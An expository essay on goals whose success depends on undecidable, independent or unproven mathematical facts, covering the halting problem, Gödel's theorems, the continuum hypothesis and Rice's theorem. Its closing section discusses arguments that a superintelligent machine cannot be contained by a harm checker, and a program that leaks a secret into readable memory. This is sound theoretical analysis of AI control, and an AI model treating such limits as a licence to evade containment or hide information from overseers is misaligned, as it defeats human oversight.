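# Goals that depend on undecidable or unproven mathematical facts

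## Goals that depend on mathematical facts: the basic ideas and one example

An agent is anything that chooses among acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most goals depend on facts about the physical world, such as whether it will rain, but some also depend on mathematical facts. An engineer may want a controller program that never freezes, a gambler may have a bet on a remote digit of π, and a mathematician may hope that a conjecture is true. A goal predicate is the condition that must hold for a goal to be satisfied. In these examples, the predicate mentions a program, a number or a conjecture.

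Unlike the weather, mathematical facts cannot be changed. An agent can also learn some of them without any new observation of the world. For example, it can find a digit of π by calculation alone, although the calculation may be too long for it to carry out. Other mathematical questions cannot be settled at all by the agent's accepted methods of proof. Logicians, computer scientists and decision theorists have each studied part of what follows from this. Their work is connected by the question of when a goal of this kind gives an agent a reason to choose one action over another.

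### Programs, halting and proof

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. To prove things about programs in general, mathematicians use the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a device with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads one square, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, based only on the current state and symbol. The tape has no end, and the machine may take as long as it needs. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can solve any problem that some mechanical procedure can solve. A proof that no Turing machine can solve a problem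 is therefore strong evidence that no computer will ever solve it.

A machine halts when it reaches a special state in which it has nothing left to do. Some machines never reach that state. One of the encyclopedia's examples has only two rules. If it is in its first state on a blank square, it leaves the square blank, moves right and enters its second state. If it is in its second state on a blank square, it writes a symbol, moves right and returns to its first state. Anyone can see from these rules that the machine runs forever on a blank tape.

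Other programs are just as short, but it is much harder to tell whether they halt. One goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and halts at the first that is not. It runs forever exactly if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach conjectured to Leonhard Euler in 1742. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, in which each of the two summands need only have an odd number of prime factors (a prime has one). The original conjecture remained open, according to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, so it was still unknown whether the program halts.

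Only a run that ends or a proof can settle such a question for good. A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom, which the reasoner accepts without proof, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, logicians require that a mechanical method can recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules. A program can therefore check any finished proof, though it may not be able to find one. Two sets of axioms come up often: Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. Here, a set of axioms is sound if every statement about whole numbers that it proves is true.

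### Undecidable, independent and unproven

*Undecidable Problems* (Poonen, 2012) separates two technical senses of the word "undecidable". A mathematical statement can also be unproven without being undecidable in either sense. People often use "undecidable" for any mathematical question that seems out of reach, which hides differences that matter a great deal to an agent.

An undecidable problem is a class of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually halts on a given input. Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program H that takes the text of any program as input and halts exactly if that program would run forever on its own text. When run on its own text, H would then halt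 exactly if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so a program that solves the halting problem cannot exist.

The result applies to the class as a whole, not to its individual members. Poonen points out that a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense. If one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them gives the right answer about Goldbach's conjecture. We do not know which, but decidability requires only that such a program exists. It is therefore a mistake to call the question of whether one fixed program halts undecidable.

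An independent statement is a single sentence that a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes. Poonen's example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes this claim. Independence is relative to the axioms named. Any sentence that one system fails to prove is provable in another, such as the same system with that sentence added as an axiom, though adding it gives no reason to think it true.

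Poonen gives a short argument that an undecidable problem leads to independent sentences. Take an undecidable problem and a set of axioms that a program can list. Suppose also that a program can translate each question in the problem into a sentence, so that a proof of the sentence means the answer is yes and a proof of its negation means the answer is no. If the axioms settled every one of these sentences, a program could answer every question by generating all possible proofs until it found a proof of the sentence or its negation. No program can answer every question, so at least one of the sentences is independent of the axioms. In fact infinitely many are, because a program could store the answers to a finite list of exceptions. Applied to the halting problem, this means that whatever sound axioms of this kind an agent adopts, there are particular programs whose halting those axioms do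 not settle.

An unproven conjecture is a statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. This describes the state of research at a given date, which may change overnight. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed, stood unproven from 1859 until 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 175,187 files written in Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checks showing that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The hypothesis had been provable from ordinary assumptions all along, so its 167 years without a proof were no sign of independence. P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, was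 still open at the beginning of December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. No one can yet say whether it is provable, refutable or independent of the usual axioms.

### The lamp

A small example shows how such facts affect choice. An agent controls a lamp and has the full text of a fixed program, M. It scores 10 if the lamp is on and M never halts, or if the lamp is off and M halts. Otherwise it scores 0. M might be the Goldbach program above, or any other program whose behaviour the agent does not know. The score measures how well the agent has met its goal, and nobody has to be able to verify it. This matters because no finite run of M can show that M never halts.

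The agent may still find one answer more likely than the other. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent's credence that M never halts is 0.7, and its credence that M halts is 0.3.

Decision theorists usually use expected utility to turn credences into choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The agent has two acts (take it or leave it), and there are two states of the world that the agent does not control (rain or no rain). Each pair of act and state has an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. If rain has probability 0.6, and leaving the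 umbrella is worth 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather, then leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it is worth 5 in either weather, so taking it is better. The lamp example can be analyzed in the same way.

| | M never halts (credence 0.7) | M halts (credence 0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Lamp off | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The agent should turn the lamp on. More generally, if p is its credence that M never halts, "on" is worth 10p and "off" is worth 10(1 − p). "On" is better when p is above one half, "off" is better when p is below one half, and they tie at exactly one half. Any credence above or below one half is therefore enough for the agent to choose without a proof.

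This calculation assumes that the agent's credence about M is the same whichever act it imagines performing. That seems harmless when M searches through the even numbers, but less clearly so if M contains a simulation of the agent, because the agent's choice may then be evidence about what M does.

The figure of 0.7 is harder to defend. Rain and dry weather are both real possibilities, but whether M halts is a mathematical fact, so one of the two columns in the table describes something impossible. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with an observer who knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. If the input came from an unseen coin toss, the observer has empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove. The uncertainty is logical if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and the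 observer has not worked that out, because the answer already follows from what the observer accepts.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since any statement implies a mathematical truth that the axioms prove. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything. Likewise, if the agent's axioms settle whether M halts, the law permits only credences of 0 and 1. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that classical accounts of rational belief assume logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. No actual agent does. Much of the recent work on the subject began at the Machine Intelligence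 Research Institute (MIRI), whose notice *New report* (2015) introduced a paper on the problem by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In the abstract, they observe that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, and that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed.

### Four ways a mathematical fact can enter a goal

The lamp agent's goal is to make its act match a fact. Other agents' goals depend on the same fact in different ways, which are easy to confuse because we describe them in similar words.

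An agent may want to find out whether M halts. The goal has to require something more than a correct answer, such as a proof or correct answers across a whole class of programs, because an agent that says "never" without checking may well be right. The agent can then act mostly by computing, either running M for longer or searching for a proof that it never halts. If M halts, running it long enough will show this, but if it doesn't, the agent needs a proof, which its axioms may not allow.

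The lamp goal requires the agent to act in accordance with the fact, and a bet on a digit of π has the same structure. The agent controls the lamp but not M. The agent can succeed by luck and may never learn that it has succeeded.

In other cases, the agent chooses the program. It may want to build one that never halts, or one that sorts every list correctly. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an ambitious case, in which an agent designs a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. What any given program does is as fixed as what M does, but the builder chooses which program to write, and so chooses which mathematical fact its success depends on. If the goal is a program that never halts, a sensible builder can use the two-rule machine described above and avoid programs whose halting is hard to settle.

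Finally, an agent may want a mathematical fact to hold for its own sake, such as that the program M never halts. Unplugging a computer that is running M does not affect whether this goal is met, because the goal concerns what M's instructions lead to, not what happens to the hardware. Mathematicians do have hopes of this sort about conjectures. Whether such a hope can be a goal, in the sense of something that steers behaviour, is disputed. The dispute bears on the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* sums up as the claim that an agent is as tractable as its goal.

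"Make sure that the program never halts" could express either of the last two goals. It is a request to build a program that never halts if the programmer is free to rewrite the code, but a wish about a mathematical fact if the program's text is fixed.

### Actionable and hollow goals

A goal is actionable if, given what the agent can compute or believe, it favours some available act over another. The lamp goal is actionable for an agent with a credence of 0.7, since it favours "on". A goal is hollow if it favours no available act over any other, whatever the agent computes or believes. The lamp goal becomes hollow if the payment is changed so that the agent receives 10 if M never halts and 0 if M halts, regardless of the lamp. The two rows of the table are then identical. As long as p does not depend on the act, "on" and "off" are each worth 10p, so neither is better, whatever the value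 of p. Some wishes about mathematical facts may not reduce to a table like this one, because an agent usually has more options than two positions of a switch, and p may depend on the act.

Plenty of goals are neither actionable nor hollow. At a credence of exactly one half, the original lamp goal favours neither switch position, but even slight evidence about M would break the tie. If the agent can also delay the choice and run M for another hour, the goal may favour that act. Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, an agent that wants a certain scrambled summary (a "hash") of the quantum state of the whole universe to equal zero as often as possible. Some acts would presumably serve this goal better than others, but nobody could work out which, even for a large reward. The goal therefore gives no guidance, though it would guide an agent that somehow had the relevant beliefs.

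Whether a goal is actionable depends on the agent as well as the goal. More computing power or better grounds for belief can make a goal actionable, but a hollow goal stays hollow however much the agent thinks. The remaining question is which of the four kinds of goal are actionable, and for which agents. For the lamp, the answer depends largely on whether a number like 0.7 can be better than a guess when the agent has no proof and may never have one.

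## Statements an agent's axioms cannot settle, from 1931 onward

The lamp agent needs a credence only when it has no proof, and because the halting problem is undecidable, sometimes no proof exists from its axioms. Kurt Gödel had already shown this in 1931, five years before Turing described his machines, by using the axioms to construct a specific sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved from them.

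### Gödel's two theorems

Let F be a set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, as Peano arithmetic does, and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel gave every symbol, formula and proof a code number, so "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is a relation between numbers. Because a mechanical method can check proofs, F can settle each case of this relation by calculation, just as it can settle whether 7 × 8 is 56. "The formula with code y is provable" then becomes the arithmetical statement that some number x stands in this relation to y.

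Gödel also needed a sentence about its own code. He constructed it by substitution, because a sentence cannot contain the numeral for its own code, which would be longer than the sentence. For any property A of numbers that F can express, let B(x) be the formula "A is true of the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x". Let b be the code of B, and let D be the sentence that results from putting b into B. D is true exactly if A is true of the code of the sentence that results from putting b into the formula with code b. That sentence is D, so D is true exactly if A is true of D's code, and F proves this equivalence.

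Now let A be the property of coding an unprovable formula. The construction gives a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this literally, since F proves only that G and the claim that G is unprovable have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

The first incompleteness theorem follows in two steps. Suppose F proved G. The proof would have a code number, and a calculation in F would verify that this number codes a proof of G, so F would prove that G is provable. By the equivalence, F would then also prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G, which means G is true. Suppose instead that F proved the negation of G. It would then prove that a proof of G exists when none does, so F would not be sound. In 1936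 J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence for which consistency alone rules out both a proof and a refutation.

The second theorem concerns F's own consistency, which can be stated in arithmetic as "no number codes a proof in F of 0 = 1". The argument that a consistent F does not prove G uses only elementary facts about finite proofs, so F can reproduce it in terms of code numbers. F therefore proves "if F is consistent, then G". A consistent F of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G, which the first theorem rules out. A stronger system may prove F's consistency, as ZFC does for Peano arithmetic.

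A program can list every proof from F and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If F is consistent, the program never halts, but an agent that reasons only from F cannot prove this. If the lamp agent's program M is this contradiction search, more computing will not enable the agent to prove that M never halts.

Some mathematical theories have no such gaps. According to the encyclopedia, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that its axioms settle every statement in its language. The elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations is also complete, and a program can decide every question in either theory. An agent whose goal predicates use only one of these languages never encounters an independent statement.

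### Goodstein's theorem

Gödel's sentences look artificial, but ordinary arithmetic also contains statements that Peano arithmetic leaves open. One of them concerns a process that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. It starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step writes the result in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4, and subtracts 1, and the process continues with larger bases. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. The sequence grows for a very long time but eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

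Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. His proof matches each term with an ordinal (a position in a sequence that continues beyond the whole numbers) and shows that these ordinals keep decreasing, which cannot go on forever. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic does not prove the theorem, although ZFC does. Peano arithmetic does prove, for any particular starting number, that the sequence reaches 0. An agent limited to those axioms could therefore show that a program computing the sequence halts on 4, but not that it halts on every input.

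### Why a halting question has an answer even when the axioms are silent

If a program M halts, even weak axioms are enough to prove it, because its run is a finite record that can be checked step by step. So if axioms of this strength can neither prove nor disprove that M halts, M runs forever. A proof that the question is independent of the axioms therefore also proves that M never halts, though it must use assumptions beyond those axioms. Likewise, if such axioms cannot settle Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true, because a counterexample would be a number that anyone could check.

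The axioms do not rule out the wrong answer. If F does not prove that M never halts, then F remains consistent when the false axiom "M halts" is added. By a theorem from Gödel's 1929 dissertation, every consistent set of axioms of this kind has a model, a structure in which all of them are true. In a model of the enlarged system, M "halts" after some number of steps, but that number cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary whole number, because F proves that M is still running at each of those steps. The model must therefore be non-standard, meaning that it contains extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. F is true of both the ordinary numbers and these non-standard models, and adding more axioms that a program can list does not remove the ambiguity.

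Most philosophers nevertheless hold that there is a fact about whether M halts, because they think people understand the ordinary numbers independently of any list of axioms. Even Solomon Feferman (2011), a logician who doubted much of set theory, held in his Harvard lecture *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a Definite Mathematical Problem?* that the conception of the positive integers is so clear that every statement of elementary number theory is definitely true or false.

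Waxman and Warren dissent, arguing that it is hard to explain how human language could give even basic arithmetic a determinate meaning. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins also doubts that "1, 2, 3, and so on" picks out a single structure. In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), he points out that the standard proof that the whole numbers are unique presupposes the notion of an arbitrary set of whole numbers, which is less clear than the numbers themselves. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Hamkins's multiverse and ultrafinitism* replied that nobody can form a clear idea of the non-standard models without first grasping the standard one.

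### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis (CH) is Georg Cantor's claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), if consistent, cannot refute CH, and Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either, so CH is independent of ZFC.

Gödel built a restricted universe of sets called L. It starts with the empty set, and each later stage adds only those sets that a formula can define from the sets already present. Van Atten and Kennedy explain in *Gödel’s Modernism* that the purpose of this restriction is to keep count of the subsets of each set. The axioms of ZFC are true in L, and L contains so few sets of whole numbers that CH is true there too. A refutation of CH from ZFC would therefore make CH both true and false in L. Gödel found the main step one night in June 1937,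 announced the result in 1938 and published a full account in 1940.

In 1963 Cohen instead enlarged a universe of sets, using a method called forcing. Hamkins compares it to adding √2 to the rational numbers, where one new object brings in everything that can be built from it. Each object in the larger universe has a name in the original one, which lets mathematicians control what becomes true. Cohen added so many new real numbers to L that a set of intermediate size appeared, while all the axioms of ZFC stayed true. Later work showed that forcing can make CH true or false starting from any universe.

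Van Atten and Kennedy distinguish sentences whose truth becomes evident from the proof of their independence, such as a Gödel sentence, from those whose truth does not. The proof doesn't help with the continuum hypothesis, because its independence is equally compatible with its being true or false.

### Whether CH is true or false at all

Gödel thought the continuum hypothesis (CH) must be either true or false. In *What is Cantor's continuum problem?* (1947), he argued that Cantor's definition of infinite number is the only way to extend "how many" to infinite sets, so the question of how many points there are on a line has a definite meaning. On this realist view, the independence of CH shows only that ZFC describes the sets incompletely. Gödel proposed looking for new axioms, which mathematicians might accept either because they are evident or because their consequences are so good, and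 he expected such an axiom to refute CH.

The main reply is that the search has not produced an axiom that people accept. The most natural candidates are large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the axioms of this type then under consideration leave CH open. In 1976 Donald Martin, who thought CH meaningful, warned that the sceptics' case would grow stronger as long as no new axiom decided the question (quoted in Feferman's lecture). *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2025), the introduction to a journal issue on the dispute, reports that many proposed extensions of ZFC contradict one another and that none has become the accepted theory.

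Feferman concluded that CH is "inherently vague". *CH and mathematics* (Silver, 2008) quotes at length his explanation that nobody can sharpen the notions behind such a problem without changing its subject. CH concerns arbitrary sets of whole numbers, whether or not any formula defines them. Narrowing "arbitrary" to "belonging to L" gives the question an answer, but the question is then no longer about arbitrary sets. Feferman also saw no independent mathematical reality that could fix the meaning instead. In a mailing-list post, *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?* (Feferman, 1997), he admitted that his belief rested on a "gut feeling", though one with grounds in history and philosophy.

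Classical logic accepts "A or not A" for every statement A, but intuitionistic logic does not accept it as a general principle. As a formal test, Feferman later proposed using classical logic only where the subject is definite, and intuitionistic logic elsewhere, then checking whether the resulting system proves "CH or not CH". He conjectured that a system that accepts the set of real numbers, but does not assume that every set has a set of all its subsets, does not prove "CH or not CH".

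Rathjen (2016), in *Indefiniteness in Semi-Intuitionistic Set Theories*, proved Feferman's conjecture that this system cannot prove "CH or not CH". Such a proof would yield a generalised kind of computation that takes the real numbers of a universe as input and returns one of the two alternatives. In a universe where CH is false, the computation would have to return "not CH" by some definite stage. Rathjen extended such a universe to make CH true, without adding any real numbers or changing anything before that stage. The computation would still return "not CH", which would now be wrong, so no such proof exists. How much this supports Feferman depends on whether one shares his doubts about the set of all sets of real numbers. Feferman noted in his lecture that the system does prove "CH or not CH" if it assumes that every set has a set of all its subsets.

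Critics reply that Feferman's case rests on a judgement that "arbitrary subset" is not clear enough, and that he gives no sharp standard of clarity. Parsons (2016), in *Reply to Feferman, Koellner, Tait, and Sieg*, likewise criticises a priori arguments that CH has no truth value. Feferman also pointed out that CH was first on David Hilbert's list of problems in 1900 but was absent from the Millennium Prize list of 2000. This is weaker evidence, because a prize committee might equally avoid a halting question that only large cardinal axioms can settle, and Feferman would have regarded that question as definite.

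Hamkins instead concludes from the independence results that there are many universes of sets, all real, and that CH is true in some and false in others. Set theorists already know in detail how CH behaves across these universes, and he considers this knowledge the answer to the question. He predicts that no new axiom will settle CH in the way Gödel hoped, because mathematicians who know both kinds of universe will doubt any axiom that excludes one kind.

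In 1986, Chris Freiling proposed an axiom based on throwing darts at the real line. Suppose each real number is assigned a set of reals that can be listed in a sequence, and two darts are thrown. Once the first has landed at x, the second will almost certainly miss the set assigned to x, and by symmetry the first should miss the set assigned to the number the second hits. Freiling's axiom asserts only that, for every such assignment, there are two numbers that each lie outside the other's set. He proved that it is equivalent to the negation of the continuum hypothesis. Most mathematicians did not accept this as a solution. They knew of sets for which intuitions about random darts fail, and they treated the argument as a warning about those intuitions.

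The main objection to Hamkins concerns the whole numbers. Barton and Waxman, in *Is the radical multiverse view coherent?*, take him to hold that a matter is determinate only if it has the same answer in every model of ZFC. But what counts as a model of ZFC depends on what counts as a finite formula, which depends in turn on the whole numbers, and these differ between models. The view therefore makes it indeterminate what a model of ZFC is. Picollo and Waxman discuss a related objection, due to Hilary Putnam among others, that if there are many true arithmetics then there is no objective fact about what counts as a proof. Barton and Waxman allow that Hamkins could treat the whole numbers as determinate and keep many universes of sets, though he would have to give up part of his original view. For an agent, every halting question would then have one answer, while CH would still have several.

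### Absoluteness

Mathematicians use disputed parts of set theory in proofs, so a goal about halting might still seem to depend on them. One example is the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each, even when nobody can define such a function. ZFC is the system ZF with this axiom added.

In 1961 Joseph Shoenfield proved that a large class of statements are absolute, meaning that they have the same truth value in L as in the full universe of sets. The class includes every statement about whole numbers, because L leaves out many sets but has the same whole numbers as the full universe, and programs run the same way in both. Suppose ZFC proves that M never halts. Working in ZF alone, a mathematician can construct L, show that the axiom of choice is true there, and conclude that M never halts in L. Since M behaves the same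 way outside L, ZF also proves that M never halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* states this result for all Turing machines.

CH is also true in L, so assuming it proves nothing new about halting either. Assuming that CH is false also proves nothing new about halting, because forcing adds no whole numbers to the universe it enlarges. The agent can therefore leave both the axiom of choice and CH undecided without losing any answer about M. Some large cardinal axioms, however, settle halting questions that ZFC leaves open.

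### What the agent can do

If the lamp agent learns that its axioms do not settle the statement its score depends on, it can adopt stronger axioms, redefine the goal in terms of a particular theory or model, or rely on its credence in the statement.

An agent that wants stronger axioms can start by adding the statement that its present axioms F are consistent. The new system proves that a search for a contradiction in F never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency. The agent can add that statement too, and so on. In 1939 Turing studied such progressions of theories, which continue past all the finite stages. Stage ω combines the axioms of every finite stage, and stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent. He showed that for every program M that never halts, the stages can be described in such a way that stage ω + 1 proves that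 M never halts.

The description is a program that lists the axioms of the finite stages while running M, and adds the axioms of stage ω + 1 to stage ω if M ever halts. In that case stage ω would prove its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 includes the consistency of stage ω as an axiom, so it proves that M never halts. But the program describes a proper sequence of theories only if M never halts, which is what the agent wanted to know. In 1962 Feferman replaced the consistency statements with a stronger principle, roughly that if each instance of a formula is provable, then the formula is true of every number. His progressions reach every true statement of arithmetic, but an agent has the same difficulty choosing the right description.

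Large cardinal axioms imply an answer to the question rather than just restating it. If there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that the operations of ZFC cannot reach from below, then the sets below it form a model of ZFC. ZFC is then consistent, so the contradiction search for ZFC never halts. Programmers have written this search out as explicit Turing machines. Hamkins notes that supporters of large cardinal axioms cite their increasingly stable consequences, which are evidence for the axioms but not proof. Consistency alone would not be enough to justify an axiom. An agent that added the false axiom "the search halts" to a consistent ZFC would never derive a contradiction, but it would turn the lamp off and score 0.

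New axioms about halting change what the agent believes but not what it wants. Whether the same is true of new axioms that settle CH depends on whether CH already has a definite truth value. Suppose the agent scores 10 for having the lamp on if CH is true, or off if CH is false. It might adopt the axiom that every set belongs to L, which implies CH, and turn the lamp on. On Gödel's view, the axiom is either true or false of the sets, so the agent may be wrong to adopt it. Dana Scott showed in 1961 that the axiom is false if a measurable cardinal exists. On Feferman's view, the agent has replaced an indefinite goal with a definite one, without discovering anything about the original.

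Tying the goal to a chosen theory or model makes this replacement explicit. "CH is true in L" is a theorem, so an agent with that goal should turn the lamp on. "ZFC proves CH" is false if ZFC is consistent, so an agent with that goal should turn it off. Both goals are clear but require opposite acts, so whoever sets the goal must choose between them. For halting, such a change would introduce an error. If M is the contradiction search for Peano arithmetic, then M never halts, but Peano arithmetic does not prove this. An agent rewarded for matching what Peano arithmetic proves would leave the lamp off, although the original goal requires it to be on. A goal defined by truth in a non-standard model where M "halts" would also require the lamp to be off.

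Assigning a credence does not change the halting goal. An agent that is 0.9 confident that ZFC is consistent can turn the lamp on for the contradiction search, and it will be right or wrong about a definite fact. Some formal methods assign credences even to independent statements, and a logical inductor's credence in such a statement converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A credence in CH concerns a definite fact only if Gödel was right. If Feferman was right, the agent can still calculate that "on" is worth 7 and "off" is worth 3, but no fact would make either act successful. On Hamkins's view, either act succeeds in some universes of sets and fails in others, so the agent would need weights for how much it cares about each universe. Those weights are part of its goal, and evidence about sets could not correct them.

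## Goals about what other programs do: Rice's theorem of 1953 and its limits

Goals about the behaviour of programs are more common than goals that depend on the continuum hypothesis. Suppose that software controls a pump, and that the pump stops whenever the software outputs 0. The agent in charge of the pump receives programs from many suppliers and wants to run only those that never output 0. Unlike the lamp agent, which faced one fixed program, the pump agent keeps receiving new ones, so it would like a general method for identifying those that never output 0. Computability theory shows that no such method is right about every program.

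### The halting problem

Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable turns any proposed solution D into a program H that, when run on its own text, does the opposite of what D predicts. The proof does not depend on how D works, so it also covers programs that learn from experience or search for proofs. But each D has a different H, and another program may correctly predict whether that H halts on its own text.

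Running a program will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does, but no method can identify every program that never halts. If such a method existed, an agent could run it alongside the program until either the program halted or the method confirmed that it never would, which would solve the halting problem.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost everything else a program might do, in a theorem he proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published in 1953. A program may run forever on some inputs, so it computes a partial function, which has a value only for the inputs on which the program halts. A property of these functions is trivial if every function a program can compute has it, or if none does. Rice's theorem states that if a property is non-trivial, no program can decide, for every program text, whether the function the text computes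 has that property.

"Never outputs 0" is a non-trivial property, since a program that always outputs 1 has it and a program that always outputs 0 lacks it. To see that it is undecidable, take any program M and input w, and write a new program N that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and outputs 0 if that run ends. N then outputs 0 on every input if M halts on w, and never outputs anything if M doesn't. Writing N from M and w is mechanical, so a checker that could always tell whether a program ever outputs 0 would solve the halting problem.

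The same construction works for any non-trivial property P. A program that runs forever on every input computes the function with no values. Suppose that this function has P. (If it doesn't, use "not P" instead, which is decidable exactly if P is.) Some program Q computes a function without P, because P is non-trivial. Let N run M on w and, if that run ends, run Q on N's input. If M halts on w, N computes the same function as Q, which lacks P. If M never halts on w, N computes the function with no values, which has P. A method for deciding P would therefore again decide whether M halts on w.

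The pump agent can at least confirm every violation by running the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, until a 0 appears. For some goals, even this is impossible. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers the requirement that a program eventually answer every request. An answer to one request is no evidence about the next, and an unanswered request may still get an answer later, so no finite record can show whether the program meets the requirement.

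### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function that a program computes. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that whether a Turing machine has a given number of states is a non-trivial question, but anyone can answer it by reading the machine's rules. The pump agent can use this by accepting only programs that end with an instruction to replace any output of 0 with 1. It can check for the instruction by reading the program's text, and no program that ends this way ever outputs 0.

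The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from judging a particular program correctly. Fox stresses that it rules out a single method that works for every program, and leaves open whether someone can prove that a given program has the property. A supplier who wants to sell to the pump agent can write the program so that the property is easy to prove, and include the proof.

A time limit makes the question decidable. The agent can find out whether a program outputs 0 within T steps on a given input by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that in the worst case no method is much faster. For any checker, a programmer can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers well within the limit, its answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly T steps on some programs.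 For the same reason, it helps little that every real computer is finite. A machine with m bits of memory has only 2<sup>m</sup> states and must start repeating itself after that many steps, but for any ordinary computer that would take far too long.

Finally, the agent can use a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know". Such a checker is sound if every program it approves is safe. Pérez-Acle shows that every sound checker fails to approve some safe program about as long as the checker itself. This program searches for a certificate by which the checker would approve it, and outputs 0 if it finds one. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so a sound checker cannot approve it, the search never succeeds, and the program never outputs 0. This is Gödel's argument with approval in place of proof. Anyone who trusts the checker can see that the program is safe and add it to the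 approved list, but the new checker will miss another safe program. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs built to cause it.

How much this limits the pump agent depends on the exact wording of its goal. The agent can easily satisfy "Run only programs that never output 0" by running programs proven never to output 0 and refusing the rest. No general method can satisfy "Run every program that never outputs 0, and no others." Most practical goals lie in between, because the pump has to run some software to be useful. The agent therefore needs a checkable set that includes the programs it has to run and excludes every program that outputs 0.

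### Rice's theorem in AI safety

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a checker that decides whether running a given program on a given input would harm humans. A program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then carries out a harmful act does harm if and only if the Turing machine halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. They define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act, and they conclude that containment is impossible.

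The reduction is valid, but the conclusion depends on the second half of the definition, which requires the strategy to permit everything harmless. A strategy that blocks every program it cannot verify as harmless prevents harm without solving the halting problem, though it also blocks some harmless programs. Fox objects instead that containment may concern how a machine computes as well as what it outputs, for instance whether it writes a secret into memory that somebody else can read. Rice's theorem does not apply to such properties. This weakens the appeal to Rice's theorem more than the result itself, since a program could run an arbitrary Turing machine in isolation and write the secret into that memory only if the machine halts. Deciding whether the program leaks the secret would then require solving the halting problem. Fox also expects containment to be undecidable.

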